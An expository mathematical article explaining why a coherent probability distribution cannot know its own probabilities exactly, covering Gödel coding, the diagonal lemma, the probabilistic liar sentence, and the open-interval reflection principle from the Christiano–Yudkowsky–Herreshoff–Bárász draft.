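# Why a probability distribution cannot know its own probabilities exactly but can know them to any precision

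## What it means for a probability distribution to talk about itself

Probability distributions usually assign probabilities to events, such as a coin landing heads or a patient recovering. Since the 1950s, logicians have also studied distributions that assign every sentence of a formal language a probability between 0 and 1, including sentences no one can prove or refute. If the language is rich enough, some of its sentences are about the distribution itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an English example: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The statement is true if its probability is below 30% and false otherwise, so a distribution that knows its own probabilities exactly seems to have no consistent probability to assign it.

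Yudkowsky was announcing *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft paper he had written with Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. It came out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of AI safety. The draft shows that no coherent distribution can be certain of the exact value of every probability it assigns, but that some coherent distribution can be certain of each value to within any nonzero margin of error.

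### Sentences about sentences

Arithmetic is about numbers, so a sentence of arithmetic can mention another sentence only through a number that stands for it. Kurt Gödel introduced a way to assign such numbers in 1931. One version of his method gives each symbol of the language a number and codes a string of symbols as a product of prime powers. The first symbol's number is the exponent of 2, the second's is the exponent of 3, the third's is the exponent of 5, and so on. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the sentence 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone who knows the scheme can recover the sentence from 90. The notation 'φ', with quotation marks, stands for the code of the sentence φ. With these codes, arithmetic can express statements such as "this list of sentences is a proof of that one" as statements about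 numbers.

Self-reference comes from a result that logicians call the diagonal lemma, or fixed-point lemma. Take a theory, meaning a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them, and suppose it is strong enough for elementary arithmetic. Let F(x) be any formula of its language with one gap, x, for a number. Then there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

G ↔ F('G'),

where the arrow means "if and only if". In other words, G is provably equivalent to the claim that G's own code has the property F. For a plain example, let F(x) be "x is an even number". The lemma yields a sentence equivalent to "the code of this sentence is even". In the coding above every code has at least one factor of 2, so the sentence is true and arithmetic can prove it. Nothing has gone wrong. Whether anything does depends on F.

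The lemma produces a contradiction when applied to truth instead of evenness. Suppose the language had a predicate True, and the theory proved φ ↔ True('φ') for every sentence φ, a minimal requirement for a truth predicate. The lemma supplies a sentence G with G ↔ not True('G'), a formal version of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". But the assumption about True also gives G ↔ True('G'). Together, the two equivalences make True('G') equivalent to its own negation, so the theory is inconsistent. Alfred Tarski concluded that no consistent theory of this kind contains a truth predicate for its whole language. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes, however, that truth for sentences of limited complexity remains definable.

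The usual response to this result is to define truth for one language, the object language, in a separate metalanguage, as Tarski's *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944) does. Other logicians let the liar sentence be neither true nor false. The draft's introduction, excerpted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, calls this second approach somewhat unsatisfying. The language then has no predicate that tests whether a sentence is undefined, and there is no bound on how many sentences are. Many ordinary properties of interest in the study of self-reference also become undefined along with the pathological ones. The draft proposes using probabilities instead. A sentence that can be neither plainly true nor plainly false could still have a probability of 0.3 or 0.9, which is more informative than the label "undefined".

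### Coherent distributions

Not every assignment of numbers to sentences deserves the name of probability. An arbitrary one could give 1 to "p and not p". Write ℙ(φ) for the number between 0 and 1 that an assignment gives to φ. In the definition that Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses, ℙ is coherent if it meets three conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

1. If φ is a logical truth, ℙ(φ) = 1.
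2. If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, ℙ(φ) = ℙ(ψ).
3. ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ).

If φ is a logical truth, the third condition implies that ℙ(ψ) + ℙ(not ψ) = 1, so contradictions have probability 0. For the distribution to respect a theory T, every axiom of T must also have probability 1, and then every theorem of T does too.

The second condition, that equivalent sentences have equal values, needs stating even though it may look obvious. The draft's list left it out but included the third condition, that tautologies have value 1 and contradictions have value 0. Readers of *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a guided reading of the draft, tried to derive from that condition that "p and q" has the same value as "q and p", and could not. No such derivation exists, because one coherent distribution can supply the values for every conjunction that starts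 with p, and a different one the values for every conjunction that starts with q. The resulting values can satisfy everything on the draft's list and still differ between the two orderings. Adding the second condition rules this out, and also makes it unnecessary to state separately that contradictions have value 0.

A complete theory, or "world" for short, is a consistent theory that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. By a theorem that goes back to Haim Gaifman in 1964, ℙ is coherent exactly when there is a probability measure over worlds, a way of spreading a total weight of 1 among them, such that ℙ(φ) is always the weight of the worlds that contain φ. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe a coherent distribution as a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to give the sentences truth values.

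Suppose, for a small example, that T leaves two sentences A and B open, and that the weight is spread over the four kinds of world like this:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A false | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Then ℙ(A) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is the third condition at work, and ℙ(B) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

Getting from weights to a coherent ℙ takes only addition. Getting from a coherent ℙ to weights is harder, and the draft's proof, as the *Walkthrough* retells it, builds a world at random. It goes through a list of all the sentences in the language. Whenever the choices so far leave the next sentence open, it adds either that sentence, with its conditional probability given those choices, or its negation. In the example, A goes in with probability 0.6. If it does, B goes in with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the negation of A goes in instead, B goes in with probability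 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. The overall chance of B is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, which is ℙ(B), so deciding A first doesn't change the overall chance of B. The same holds for any sentence φ on the list. Each random choice may raise or lower the probability of φ given the choices so far, but on average it leaves that probability unchanged, and by the end the probability is 0 or 1. So φ ends up in the finished world with probability ℙ(φ).

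Yuan's example of such a T is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Many different structures satisfy those axioms, and a coherent distribution represents uncertainty about which of them is the true one. The sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" holds in some of these structures and fails in others. Conditioning the distribution on that sentence removes the structures where it fails and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

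A coherent distribution must, though, be certain of everything that T can prove. Most people would give each candidate for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π a probability of about one tenth, but a coherent distribution gives the correct digit probability 1, because a proof exists, however long. Garrabrant and colleagues compare coherence to what a reasoner could know after thinking forever. The limits on what a coherent distribution can know about itself therefore do not come from a lack of time to calculate.

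### The number ℙ(φ) and the symbol P('φ')

Up to this point ℙ is something that mathematicians describe from outside, and the sentences it covers do not mention it. To change that, the draft adds a function symbol, P, to the language. The expression P('φ') is there to serve as a name for the probability of φ. "P('φ') < 0.3" is then a sentence like any other. It has a code, it has an outer probability ℙ(P('φ') < 0.3), and P can apply to its code in turn. (*How to express self-referential probability* uses relations between codes of sentences and codes of rational numbers where the draft has a function, but the idea is similar.)

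The outer probability ℙ(φ) is a single fixed number, while P('φ') is an expression in the language whose value can vary from world to world. If ℙ(P('φ') < 0.3) = 0.8, the worlds in which P('φ') is below 0.3 have a total weight of 0.8. A distribution is certain of a sentence when that sentence has outer probability 1, and its beliefs about itself are the outer probabilities of sentences that contain P.

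Coherence does not require these beliefs to be correct. Suppose the axioms of T do not constrain P, and take any structure that satisfies them in which P has the value 1/2 at every code. The sentences true in this structure form a world. Giving that world weight 1 defines a probability measure on worlds, so the resulting ℙ is coherent, and it assigns every sentence either 0 or 1. Yet for every sentence φ, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence P('φ') = 1/2. For example, ℙ assigns 1 to 0 = 0 and 0 to 0 = 1, but it also assigns probability 1 to the statements that both of these probabilities are 1/2. P('φ') therefore differs from ℙ(φ) for every φ. A constant value of 7 would also give a coherent distribution, because coherence does not even require P to behave like a probability.

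A reflection principle takes a fact about ℙ(φ) and requires the distribution to give a specified probability, usually 1, to a matching sentence about P('φ'). The most obvious candidate is exact. For example, if ℙ(φ) = 0.6, it requires that ℙ(P('φ') = 0.6) = 1. Weaker principles require only bounds on P('φ').

The rule would be trivial to satisfy if it covered only sentences φ of the original language, which lacks P. One could take a single world of that language, give each sentence 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false, and define P to match that list. The first public version of the draft mistakenly stated its main theorem with this restriction. A reader pointed this out in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, and the reply was that a prime mark was missing and the proof already covered the extended language. In the extended language, this construction fails because the list would have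 to include sentences about the list itself. The diagonal lemma also applies to formulas that contain P. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses it to obtain a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself does not have probability 1, and a formal counterpart of Yudkowsky's 30% statement can be constructed in the same way.

### Where the question came from

Logicians used reflection principles before anyone proposed one for probabilities. For a theory T, the principle is that if T proves φ, then φ holds. This expresses the soundness of T. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove every instance of this principle for itself. Roughly, a theory can prove the soundness only of weaker theories.

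Yudkowsky explains why this bothered people who think about AI. Imagine a program that adopts a new version of its own code, or builds a successor, only after it has proved that the new system reasons soundly. It can prove this only of a system weaker than itself, and its successor has the same limitation, so each generation is mathematically weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked on this problem directly in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which they refined at the same workshop that produced the probabilistic result. Christiano's idea was that a system can still assign a probability to a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. A reasoner that cannot prove its own soundness might then still hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and rely on them. In the later *Understanding Trust*, Demski also looks to probabilistic reasoning as a possible way past Löb's theorem.

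The workshop ran from 11 to 18 November 2012, and its four participants wrote the draft. Christiano brought the outline of an idea, which was to use a fixed-point theorem to give a probability distribution consistent knowledge of itself. The group spent the week proving that one version after another could not work or would be no use for self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop should have ended, they reached a version that looked as if it might work. MIRI (2013) announced what seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. Yudkowsky claimed less for its use in self-modifying AI, the purpose that had started the work. The proof showed that a suitable distribution exists but gave no way to compute one, and nobody had yet worked through how a self-modifying program would use it. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013)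 records a talk in which Christiano presented the idea to logicians at Harvard that October.

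## The probabilistic liar and the contradiction in exact self-knowledge

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts a story from the philosopher Hilary Greaves about an employee, Alice, whose boss dislikes confident people. Alice can't hide her confidence from her boss, and she will get a promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. Suppose Alice knows all this and also knows her own degree of belief. If it is 0.4, she can work out that she will get the promotion, so she should be certain of it. If it is 0.8, she can work out that she won't get it, so her degree of belief should be 0. Whatever degree of belief she starts with, she has reason to abandon it.

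Alice's promotion depends on her belief because her boss makes it so. In arithmetic, the diagonal lemma is enough to give a sentence that is provably equivalent to a statement about its own probability.

### Building the sentence

Fix a rational number p with 0 < p ≤ 1, to serve as the threshold. (Yudkowsky's example has p = 0.3. The threshold is rational so that the language has a name for it.) The aim is a sentence G for which the theory T proves

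G ↔ P('G') < p.

This sentence is the probabilistic liar. The diagonal lemma guarantees that it exists, and the lemma's construction is short enough in this case to give in full.

Arithmetic can define a function, sub, that fills gaps. If m is the code of a formula with a gap x, then sub(m, n) is the code of the sentence that results from writing the number n wherever x occurs. Now take the formula

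P(sub(x, x)) < p.

It has a gap, x, and like every formula it has a code. Call the code d. Writing d in the gap gives the sentence

P(sub(d, d)) < p,

and this sentence is G. It is about the probability of whichever sentence has the code sub(d, d). To find that sentence, take the formula with code d and write d in its gap. The result is G again. So sub(d, d) is the code of G, and since this is a plain calculation with whole numbers, T can prove it. It follows that T proves G ↔ P('G') < p. G doesn't contain its own code anywhere. It contains instructions for calculating it.

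Because T proves the equivalence, any coherent distribution that respects T must give the two sides the same probability:

ℙ(G) = ℙ(P('G') < p).

This equation, the liar equation, means that the worlds containing G have the same total weight as the worlds in which P('G') is below p. This is consistent. In the earlier one-world example, where P is 1/2 at every code, the liar with p = 0.3 is false, and both sides of the equation are 0. The contradiction arises only when we also require the distribution to be right about its own probabilities.

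### Why no value works

Exact reflection is the requirement that, for every sentence φ and every number r,

if ℙ(φ) = r, then ℙ(P('φ') = r) = 1.

Let r be the number ℙ(G). Either r is below p or it isn't.

Suppose first that r < p.

1. By exact reflection, ℙ(P('G') = r) = 1.
2. Since r < p, T proves that if P('G') = r then P('G') < p. By coherence, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so ℙ(P('G') < p) = 1.
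3. By the liar equation, which comes from the diagonal lemma and coherence, ℙ(G) = 1.
4. So r = 1. But r < p and p ≤ 1, so r is less than 1.

Suppose instead that r ≥ p.

1. By exact reflection, ℙ(P('G') = r) = 1.
2. Since r ≥ p, T proves that if P('G') = r then P('G') is not below p. By coherence and classical logic, a sentence whose negation is certain has probability 0, so ℙ(P('G') < p) = 0.
3. By the liar equation, ℙ(G) = 0.
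4. So r = 0. But r ≥ p and p > 0, so r is more than 0.

If p = 0.3, a distribution that gives G probability 0.29 and knows that it does must also give G probability 1, because 0.29 is less than 0.3. A distribution that gives G probability 0.3 and knows that it does must also give G probability 0, because 0.3 is not less than 0.3.

In both cases, knowing r exactly settles whether G is true, and coherence then replaces r with 1 or 0. Write f(r) for the replacement. Exact reflection can hold for a sentence of this kind only at a fixed point, meaning a value with f(r) = r. For the liar, f jumps from 1 down to 0 at the threshold and never equals r on the way. Other self-referential sentences can have fixed points:

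| Sentence S is equivalent to | f(r) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| P('S') < 0.3 | 1 if r < 0.3, otherwise 0 | none |
| P('S') < 1 | 1 if r < 1, otherwise 0 | none |
| P('S') < 0 | always 0 | 0 |
| P('S') < 2 | always 1 | 1 |
| P('S') ≥ 1/2 | 1 if r ≥ 1/2, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |

The contradiction arises only when p is greater than 0 and at most 1. If p = 0, the sentence is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is negative. A distribution can consistently give that claim probability 0 and be certain that it has done so. If p = 2, the sentence is trivially true, so the distribution can give it probability 1. The contradiction still occurs at p = 1. A distribution that gives the sentence any probability below 1, and knows this, must be certain that the sentence is true and so give it probability 1. But if it gives the sentence probability 1 and knows this, it must be certain that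 the sentence is false and so give it probability 0.

The last row of the table is what Campbell-Moore calls a probabilistic truthteller. In her example, adapted from Jennifer Carr, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your degree of belief that you will manage it is at least 1/2. A degree of belief of 1 would make itself correct, and so would 0. Exact self-knowledge is possible in either case, though the probability axioms don't determine which to choose. So a sentence can be about its own probability without causing a contradiction. The liar causes one because a high probability makes it false and a low one makes it true.

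### Bounds instead of exact values

The derivation above has a gap, because step 2 in each list works only if the language has a name for r. That step uses coherence to get from the exact value to the inequality, which repairs a related problem that a reader of the first public draft noticed in the comments under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. The draft had refuted exact reflection with the sentence whose threshold is 1, but exact reflection deals with statements of the form "the probability of φ equals r", and "the probability of G is less than 1" doesn't have that form.

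Irrational numbers may lack a name in the language. *How to express self-referential probability* gives the example of a sentence with probability √2/2, about 0.707, in a language that can name only rational numbers. Sentences in that language can state that the probability is above 0.70 and below 0.71, or give bounds to any number of decimal places, but none can state the exact value. If ℙ(G) were such a number, there would be no sentence for exact reflection to apply to, and the derivation would stop at step 1.

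One remedy is to add a name for every real number. A more economical one is to replace exact values with rational bounds, since any real number lies between rational ones. The closed version of the requirement is that, for all rational a and b,

if a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, then ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) = 1.

This principle also fails, and it includes exact reflection for rational values as the case a = b. The derivation now covers every value of ℙ(G), rational or not. If ℙ(G) < p, there is a rational number b with ℙ(G) ≤ b < p. With bounds 0 and b, the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('G') ≤ b, and so to P('G') < p. By the liar equation, ℙ(G) = 1, which contradicts ℙ(G) < p. If ℙ(G) ≥ p, then with bounds p and 1 the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('G') ≥ p, so ℙ(G) = 0, which contradicts ℙ(G) ≥ p.

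These bounds can be very loose. With p = 0.3, the second half of the argument uses only the interval from 0.3 to 1. The contradiction follows even if the distribution is certain only that its probability for G is at least 0.3, which is very little self-knowledge. The endpoint causes the contradiction, because a closed bound at 0.3 distinguishes a probability of exactly 0.3 from one slightly below it, and the truth of G depends on that difference.

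It might seem that making only one of the two endpoints closed would help. Suppose the lower bound is closed and the upper one is strict:

if a ≤ ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') < b) = 1.

The same sentence refutes this. If ℙ(G) < p, the bounds 0 and p make the distribution certain that P('G') < p, and so ℙ(G) = 1. If ℙ(G) ≥ p, the bounds p and 2 make it certain that P('G') ≥ p, and so ℙ(G) = 0. (Nothing stops a bound from lying outside the range of possible probabilities, and 2 is a convenient way to put no real limit on the upper side.)

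Campbell-Moore proves essentially this result for p = 1/2. She states the requirement as two rules, which philosophers call positive and negative introspection. If the probability of φ is at least r, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is. If the probability of φ is below r, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that it is not at least r. In her proof, which is a few lines long, she singles out two consequences of coherence: sentences that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent have the same probability, and a sentence whose negation has probability 1 has probability 0.

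If instead the lower bound is strict and the upper one closed, G is no longer enough. Suppose ℙ(G) is exactly p. The distribution must then be certain that P('G') ≤ p and that P('G') is above each rational number smaller than p. That leaves open whether P('G') equals p or falls short of it by less than any of those numbers can detect, so G could still be true or false. To get a contradiction one needs a mirror sentence, H, with a closed inequality of its own:

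H ↔ P('H') ≤ p, where 0 ≤ p < 1.

If ℙ(H) ≤ p, the bounds −1 and p make the distribution assign probability 1 to P('H') ≤ p. This statement is equivalent to H, so ℙ(H) = 1, which contradicts ℙ(H) ≤ p. If ℙ(H) > p, the bounds p and 1 make the distribution assign probability 1 to P('H') > p. This statement is equivalent to the negation of H, so ℙ(H) = 0, which contradicts ℙ(H) > p.

The harmless threshold is now at the other end of the range, p = 1. There, H is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is at most 1, and a distribution can be certain of that. With p = 0 the sentence is paradoxical, because giving it probability 0 makes it true and giving it anything more makes it false. The thresholds swap because negating a liar sentence G with threshold p gives a sentence of the same form as H with threshold 1 − p, as long as P('not G') = 1 − P('G'). For example, to deny "my probability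 is below 0.3" is to assert that the probability of the denial is at most 0.7.

Campbell-Moore shows that a weaker requirement than certainty also fails. Under this requirement, a distribution may be uncertain about its probability for φ but must still defer to it. Conditional on P('φ') being at least 1/2, φ must have probability at least 1/2, and conditional on P('φ') being below 1/2, φ must have probability below 1/2. Let G be the liar with p = 1/2. If P('G') is at least 1/2, G is false, so its conditional probability is 0. If P('G') is below 1/2, G is true, so its conditional probability is 1. Both results violate the requirement, and at least one of the two conditions must have positive probability because together they cover every world. She states the principle for two people, and the argument also works if one of them defers to the other's probabilities instead of her own.

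### A two-way rule with strict inequalities

Every rule so far has had a closed endpoint somewhere. The obvious next step is to make all the bounds strict. The draft begins with a rule of this kind that runs in both directions, which the *Walkthrough* sets out as follows, for every sentence φ and all rational a and b:

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The left-to-right direction requires that whenever the distribution's probability for φ lies in an open interval, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The right-to-left direction requires that statement to be true whenever the distribution assigns it probability 1. A distribution that met both conditions would assign probability 1 to every true strict bound on its own probabilities and never to a false one.

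No coherent distribution meets both, and the draft refutes the rule with the liar whose threshold is 1, so that G ↔ P('G') < 1. The refutation is a chain of two equivalences:

ℙ(G) < 1 if and only if ℙ(P('G') < 1) = 1, if and only if ℙ(G) = 1.

The first equivalence is the two-way rule with bounds −1 and 1. The lower bound can be dropped because ℙ(G) is always greater than −1 and, by the rule with bounds −1 and 2, the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('G') being greater than −1. The second equivalence is the liar equation. Together they make "ℙ(G) is less than 1" equivalent to "ℙ(G) is 1", which is a contradiction because exactly one of these is true of any probability.

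The choice of threshold matters here, as it did not for closed bounds. With p = 0.3 the same chain gives

ℙ(G) < 0.3 if and only if ℙ(G) = 1,

and this is perfectly possible. If ℙ(G) is 0.3, or 0.5, or anything else from 0.3 up to but not including 1, both sides are false and the equivalence holds. Raising the threshold shrinks the range of values that escape in this way, and at p = 1 nothing is left of it.

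The two directions of the rule exclude different values of ℙ(G). From left to right, the rule excludes every value below 1. If ℙ(G) were 0.9, for example, the distribution would have to be certain that P('G') < 1, and so certain of G. From right to left, the rule excludes the value 1, because a distribution that is certain of G is also certain that P('G') < 1, and that certainty would have to be correct. The contradiction requires both directions, and the draft's solution keeps only the one from left to right.

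*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* reaches a harsher verdict on some similar one-way principles, but under a stronger assumption. Its basic theory contains the ordinary axioms for finitely additive probability and a rule under which anything the theory proves has probability 1. Consider the principle that if φ has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. To see what happens when one adds this to the theory as an axiom, let G again be the liar with threshold 1 and reason inside the theory:

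1. Suppose G has probability 1. By the new axiom, it is certain that G has probability 1, and so certain that G is false. Then G has probability 0, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So the theory proves that G has probability below 1. That statement is equivalent to G, so the theory proves G.
3. By the rule that theorems have probability 1, the theory proves that G has probability 1. This contradicts step 2.

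Step 3 applies the rule to a conclusion that depends on the new principle. The rule covers only what the theory proves, so this step is valid only if the principle is one of the theory's axioms. A distribution might obey the principle without assigning it probability 1, and then the argument would end at step 2, with a probability below 1 for G and no contradiction. The paper notes that its result does not rule out models in which the principle is true of every sentence.

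The same proviso applies to two principles that resemble the two directions of the draft's rule. The first is that a sentence with probability below 1 is certain to have probability below 1. The second is the converse, that a sentence certain to have probability below 1 has probability below 1. Neither can be an axiom of the basic theory. A third principle also cannot be an axiom, although the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought it uncontroversial: given that one's probability for φ is a, one's probability for φ should be a. One related principle can be an axiom: if it is certain that φ has probability 1, then φ has probability 1.

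When the draft came out, it was unclear whether a two-way rule might still work with a different kind of interval. One commenter under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* suggested closed intervals. The reply was that the draft's authors had tried them "a fair bit" without success so far, and that a tiny margin of error was nearly as good in practice. The commenter still worried about giving up more than necessary, and wrote that the margin of error would be satisfying if it were known that nothing better was possible.

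The derivations for one-way rules also rule out two-way rules with closed or half-open bounds. The left-to-right half of a two-way rule with closed bounds requires the distribution to be certain that a sentence's probability lies in every closed interval that contains it. No coherent distribution meets that requirement for the liar, and the converse only adds another requirement. The same reasoning rules out both half-open versions, with the mirror sentence H replacing G when the upper bound is the closed one. Since the liar with threshold 1 rules out strict bounds, no two-way rule can use the same kind of interval on both sides.

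### The premises

The contradiction needs five assumptions, and anyone who wants to avoid it has to give up or weaken at least one.

1. Classical logic. Every world contains either G or its negation, and in every world P('G') is either below p or not. G has no third status to retreat to.

2. Coherence. The argument uses only a small part of it: provably equivalent sentences have equal probability, consequences of certainties are certain, and a sentence whose negation is certain has probability 0. It makes no difference whether probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many sentences. Michael Caie, as *How to express self-referential probability* reports, took the conflict with introspection as a reason to doubt that rational beliefs must obey the probability axioms at all.

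3. The diagonal lemma. The language must be able to code its own sentences and apply P to the codes, and T must contain enough arithmetic to prove that G is equivalent to P('G') < p. Andy Egan and Adam Elga have argued that someone in Alice's position should refuse to believe that her promotion depends on her own doubt. Campbell-Moore replies that this way out is closed for the liar, because anyone who is certain of arithmetic is certain of the equivalence. She adds that the contradiction doesn't strictly need belief in the equivalence, only the same probability for its two sides.

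4. A sharp probability for every sentence. Both derivations start by taking ℙ(G) to be a single number, which is either below p or not. If G had only a range of probabilities, say from 0 to 1, that first step would fail.

5. Exact reflection, or one of the other rules that fail in the same way. The draft weakens this premise and keeps the other four. Its replacement uses strict bounds and runs only from ℙ(φ) to the distribution's beliefs about P('φ'). Nearly all of the derivation still works under that rule. If ℙ(G) is below p, the distribution is still certain that P('G') is below p, and if ℙ(G) is above p, it is still certain that P('G') is above p. The one case that no longer leads to a contradiction is ℙ(G) = p, because every open interval around p also contains numbers smaller than p.

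## The open-interval principle and the value it forces on the liar

The draft replaces exact reflection with a weaker requirement. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

This is open-interval reflection. An open interval contains all the numbers between two endpoints, but not the endpoints themselves. If ℙ(φ) = 0.6, the distribution must assign probability 1 to P('φ') being between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.59 and 0.61, and between any rational number below 0.6 and any rational number above it, however close together they are.

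Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, states the principle one bound at a time. If ℙ(φ) > a, the distribution assigns probability 1 to P('φ') > a, and if ℙ(φ) < a, it assigns probability 1 to P('φ') < a. When a can be any rational number, this is equivalent to the open-interval version. If a lower bound and an upper bound each have probability 1, so does the interval between them. Conversely, a single bound is equivalent to an interval whose other endpoint is −1 or 2, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

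### What each part of the principle does

The endpoints are rational so that the language has names for them. Even if ℙ(φ) is irrational, rational bounds are enough to separate it from every other real number.

Both bounds are strict because a closed bound at either end would bring back the contradiction. Strict bounds still cover sentences with probability 0 or 1, since a can be less than 0 and b can be greater than 1. For example, if φ has probability 1, its probability lies between 0.999 and 1.001, so the distribution must assign probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies strictly between those numbers. The principle doesn't require the distribution to assign probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') is at most 1.

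The principle runs only from ℙ(φ) to beliefs about P('φ'). A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* worried about this and compared the principle to theories of truth that keep only half of Tarski's equivalence. A theory that keeps "if A, then True('A')" and drops the converse can count too many sentences as true, sometimes both a sentence and its negation. Perhaps a distribution could likewise satisfy the one-way principle trivially, by being certain of every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b.

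Coherence prevents this. P('φ') has a single value in each world, so no coherent distribution can be certain both that P('φ') is below 0.4 and that it is above 0.5. Each certainty that the principle requires therefore excludes other beliefs. If ℙ(φ) = 0.6, the distribution is certain that P('φ') > 0.59, and so it must give probability 0 to the statement that P('φ') is between 0.2 and 0.5. In general, for all rational a and b,

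if ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

To prove this, suppose ℙ(φ) were below a. The distribution would be certain that P('φ') < a, so the statement that P('φ') lies between a and b would have probability 0. The same reasoning applies if ℙ(φ) is above b. The *Walkthrough* calls this the "other direction" of the principle, though its bounds are closed and the original's are strict. The commenter found the condition "> 0" the strangest thing about it. The condition is surprisingly strong, because if the distribution gives even a tiny probability to a statement with closed bounds, the bounds are correct. When a and b are equal, the statement is about an exact value, so the distribution can't divide its belief between P('φ') = 0.6 and P('φ') = 0.7. It can give positive probability only to the true value.

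Finally, φ can be any sentence of the extended language, including sentences that the principle itself produces. Suppose again that ℙ(φ) = 0.6, and let ψ be the sentence 0.59 < P('φ') < 0.61. The principle gives ψ probability 1. Applying the principle to ψ gives probability 1 to the statement P('ψ') > 0.999, and the principle applies to that statement too. The distribution thus has accurate beliefs about its beliefs about its beliefs, to any number of levels. The principle also covers the liar sentences.

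### The only value left for the liar

Let G be the liar with a rational threshold p, where 0 < p ≤ 1, so that T proves G ↔ P('G') < p. The liar equation ℙ(G) = ℙ(P('G') < p) holds as before.

Two steps of the earlier derivation still work. If ℙ(G) > p, the principle with bounds p and 2 implies that the distribution gives probability 1 to G being false, so ℙ(G) = 0. If ℙ(G) < p, the principle with bounds −1 and p implies that ℙ(G) = 1. Each result contradicts the assumption that led to it.

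That leaves ℙ(G) = p. Exact reflection and closed bounds exclude this value too, because they require the distribution to assign probability 1 to P('G') ≥ p, and so probability 0 to G. Open-interval reflection requires probability 1 only for statements of the form a < P('G') < b, where a < p < b. Since each such interval contains values on both sides of p, the statement implies neither P('G') < p nor P('G') ≥ p. Combining finitely many of these statements doesn't help, because their intervals overlap in another open interval around p. So the principle forces ℙ(G) to be p, and this argument doesn't rule that value out.

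Although one argument fails to reach a contradiction, another sentence, or several sentences together, might still cause one. The draft rules this out with a fixed-point theorem, which shows that some coherent distribution satisfies the principle for all sentences at once.

Maurmann describes p as the only "stable" possibility, since a lower probability would have to rise to 1 and a higher one would have to fall to 0. Any correction at p would require distinguishing p from numbers just below it.

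Something similar happens with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences each day and improves them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers a sequence of liar sentences, where the sentence for day n is true if and only if the algorithm gives it a probability below p on that day. The algorithm's probabilities for these sentences converge to p. The paper also gives a human example, in which someone asks how likely it is that at precisely 10am tomorrow you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. A high probability gives you a reason to lower it and a low one gives you a reason to raise it, so you would naturally settle close to 80%. A logical inductor approaches the threshold as it learns how these sentences work, whereas ℙ is fixed and ℙ(G) is exactly p.

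There is a liar sentence for every rational threshold above 0 and up to 1, so the distribution must take all of these values. A question in the comments under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* was whether a distribution could use only the values 0 and 1. It can't, because the liar with threshold 0.5 must have probability 0.5. The distribution also can't put all its weight on finitely many worlds, because finitely many weights have only finitely many sums, and the liar sentences must have infinitely many different probabilities.

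The same two steps show that the mirror sentence H, with H ↔ P('H') ≤ p and 0 ≤ p < 1, must also have probability p. The principle constrains a probabilistic truthteller less. Let S be equivalent to P('S') > p, for a rational p strictly between 0 and 1. By the open-interval principle, ℙ(S) must be 1 if it is above p and 0 if it is below p. Each value is consistent with the assumption that leads to it. This argument also leaves p possible, although exact reflection would have excluded it. Maurmann finds this unsatisfying, because the principle doesn't determine which of the three values a given truthteller has.

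### The 30% sentence in numbers

In Yudkowsky's example p is 0.3, so ℙ(G) = 0.3. Three beliefs about P('G') follow:

1. Since 0.3 is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, open-interval reflection gives ℙ(0.2999 < P('G') < 0.3001) = 1.
2. By the liar equation, ℙ(P('G') < 0.3) = ℙ(G) = 0.3.
3. In every world P('G') is either below 0.3 or at least 0.3, so by coherence ℙ(P('G') ≥ 0.3) = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The worlds therefore fall into two groups:

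| Total weight | P('G') in these worlds | G in these worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | above 0.2999 and below 0.3 | true |
| 0.7 | at least 0.3 and below 0.3001 | false |

Yudkowsky loosely describes the second group as the chance of being "a tiny bit over" 0.3, but it also includes any worlds in which P('G') is exactly 0.3.

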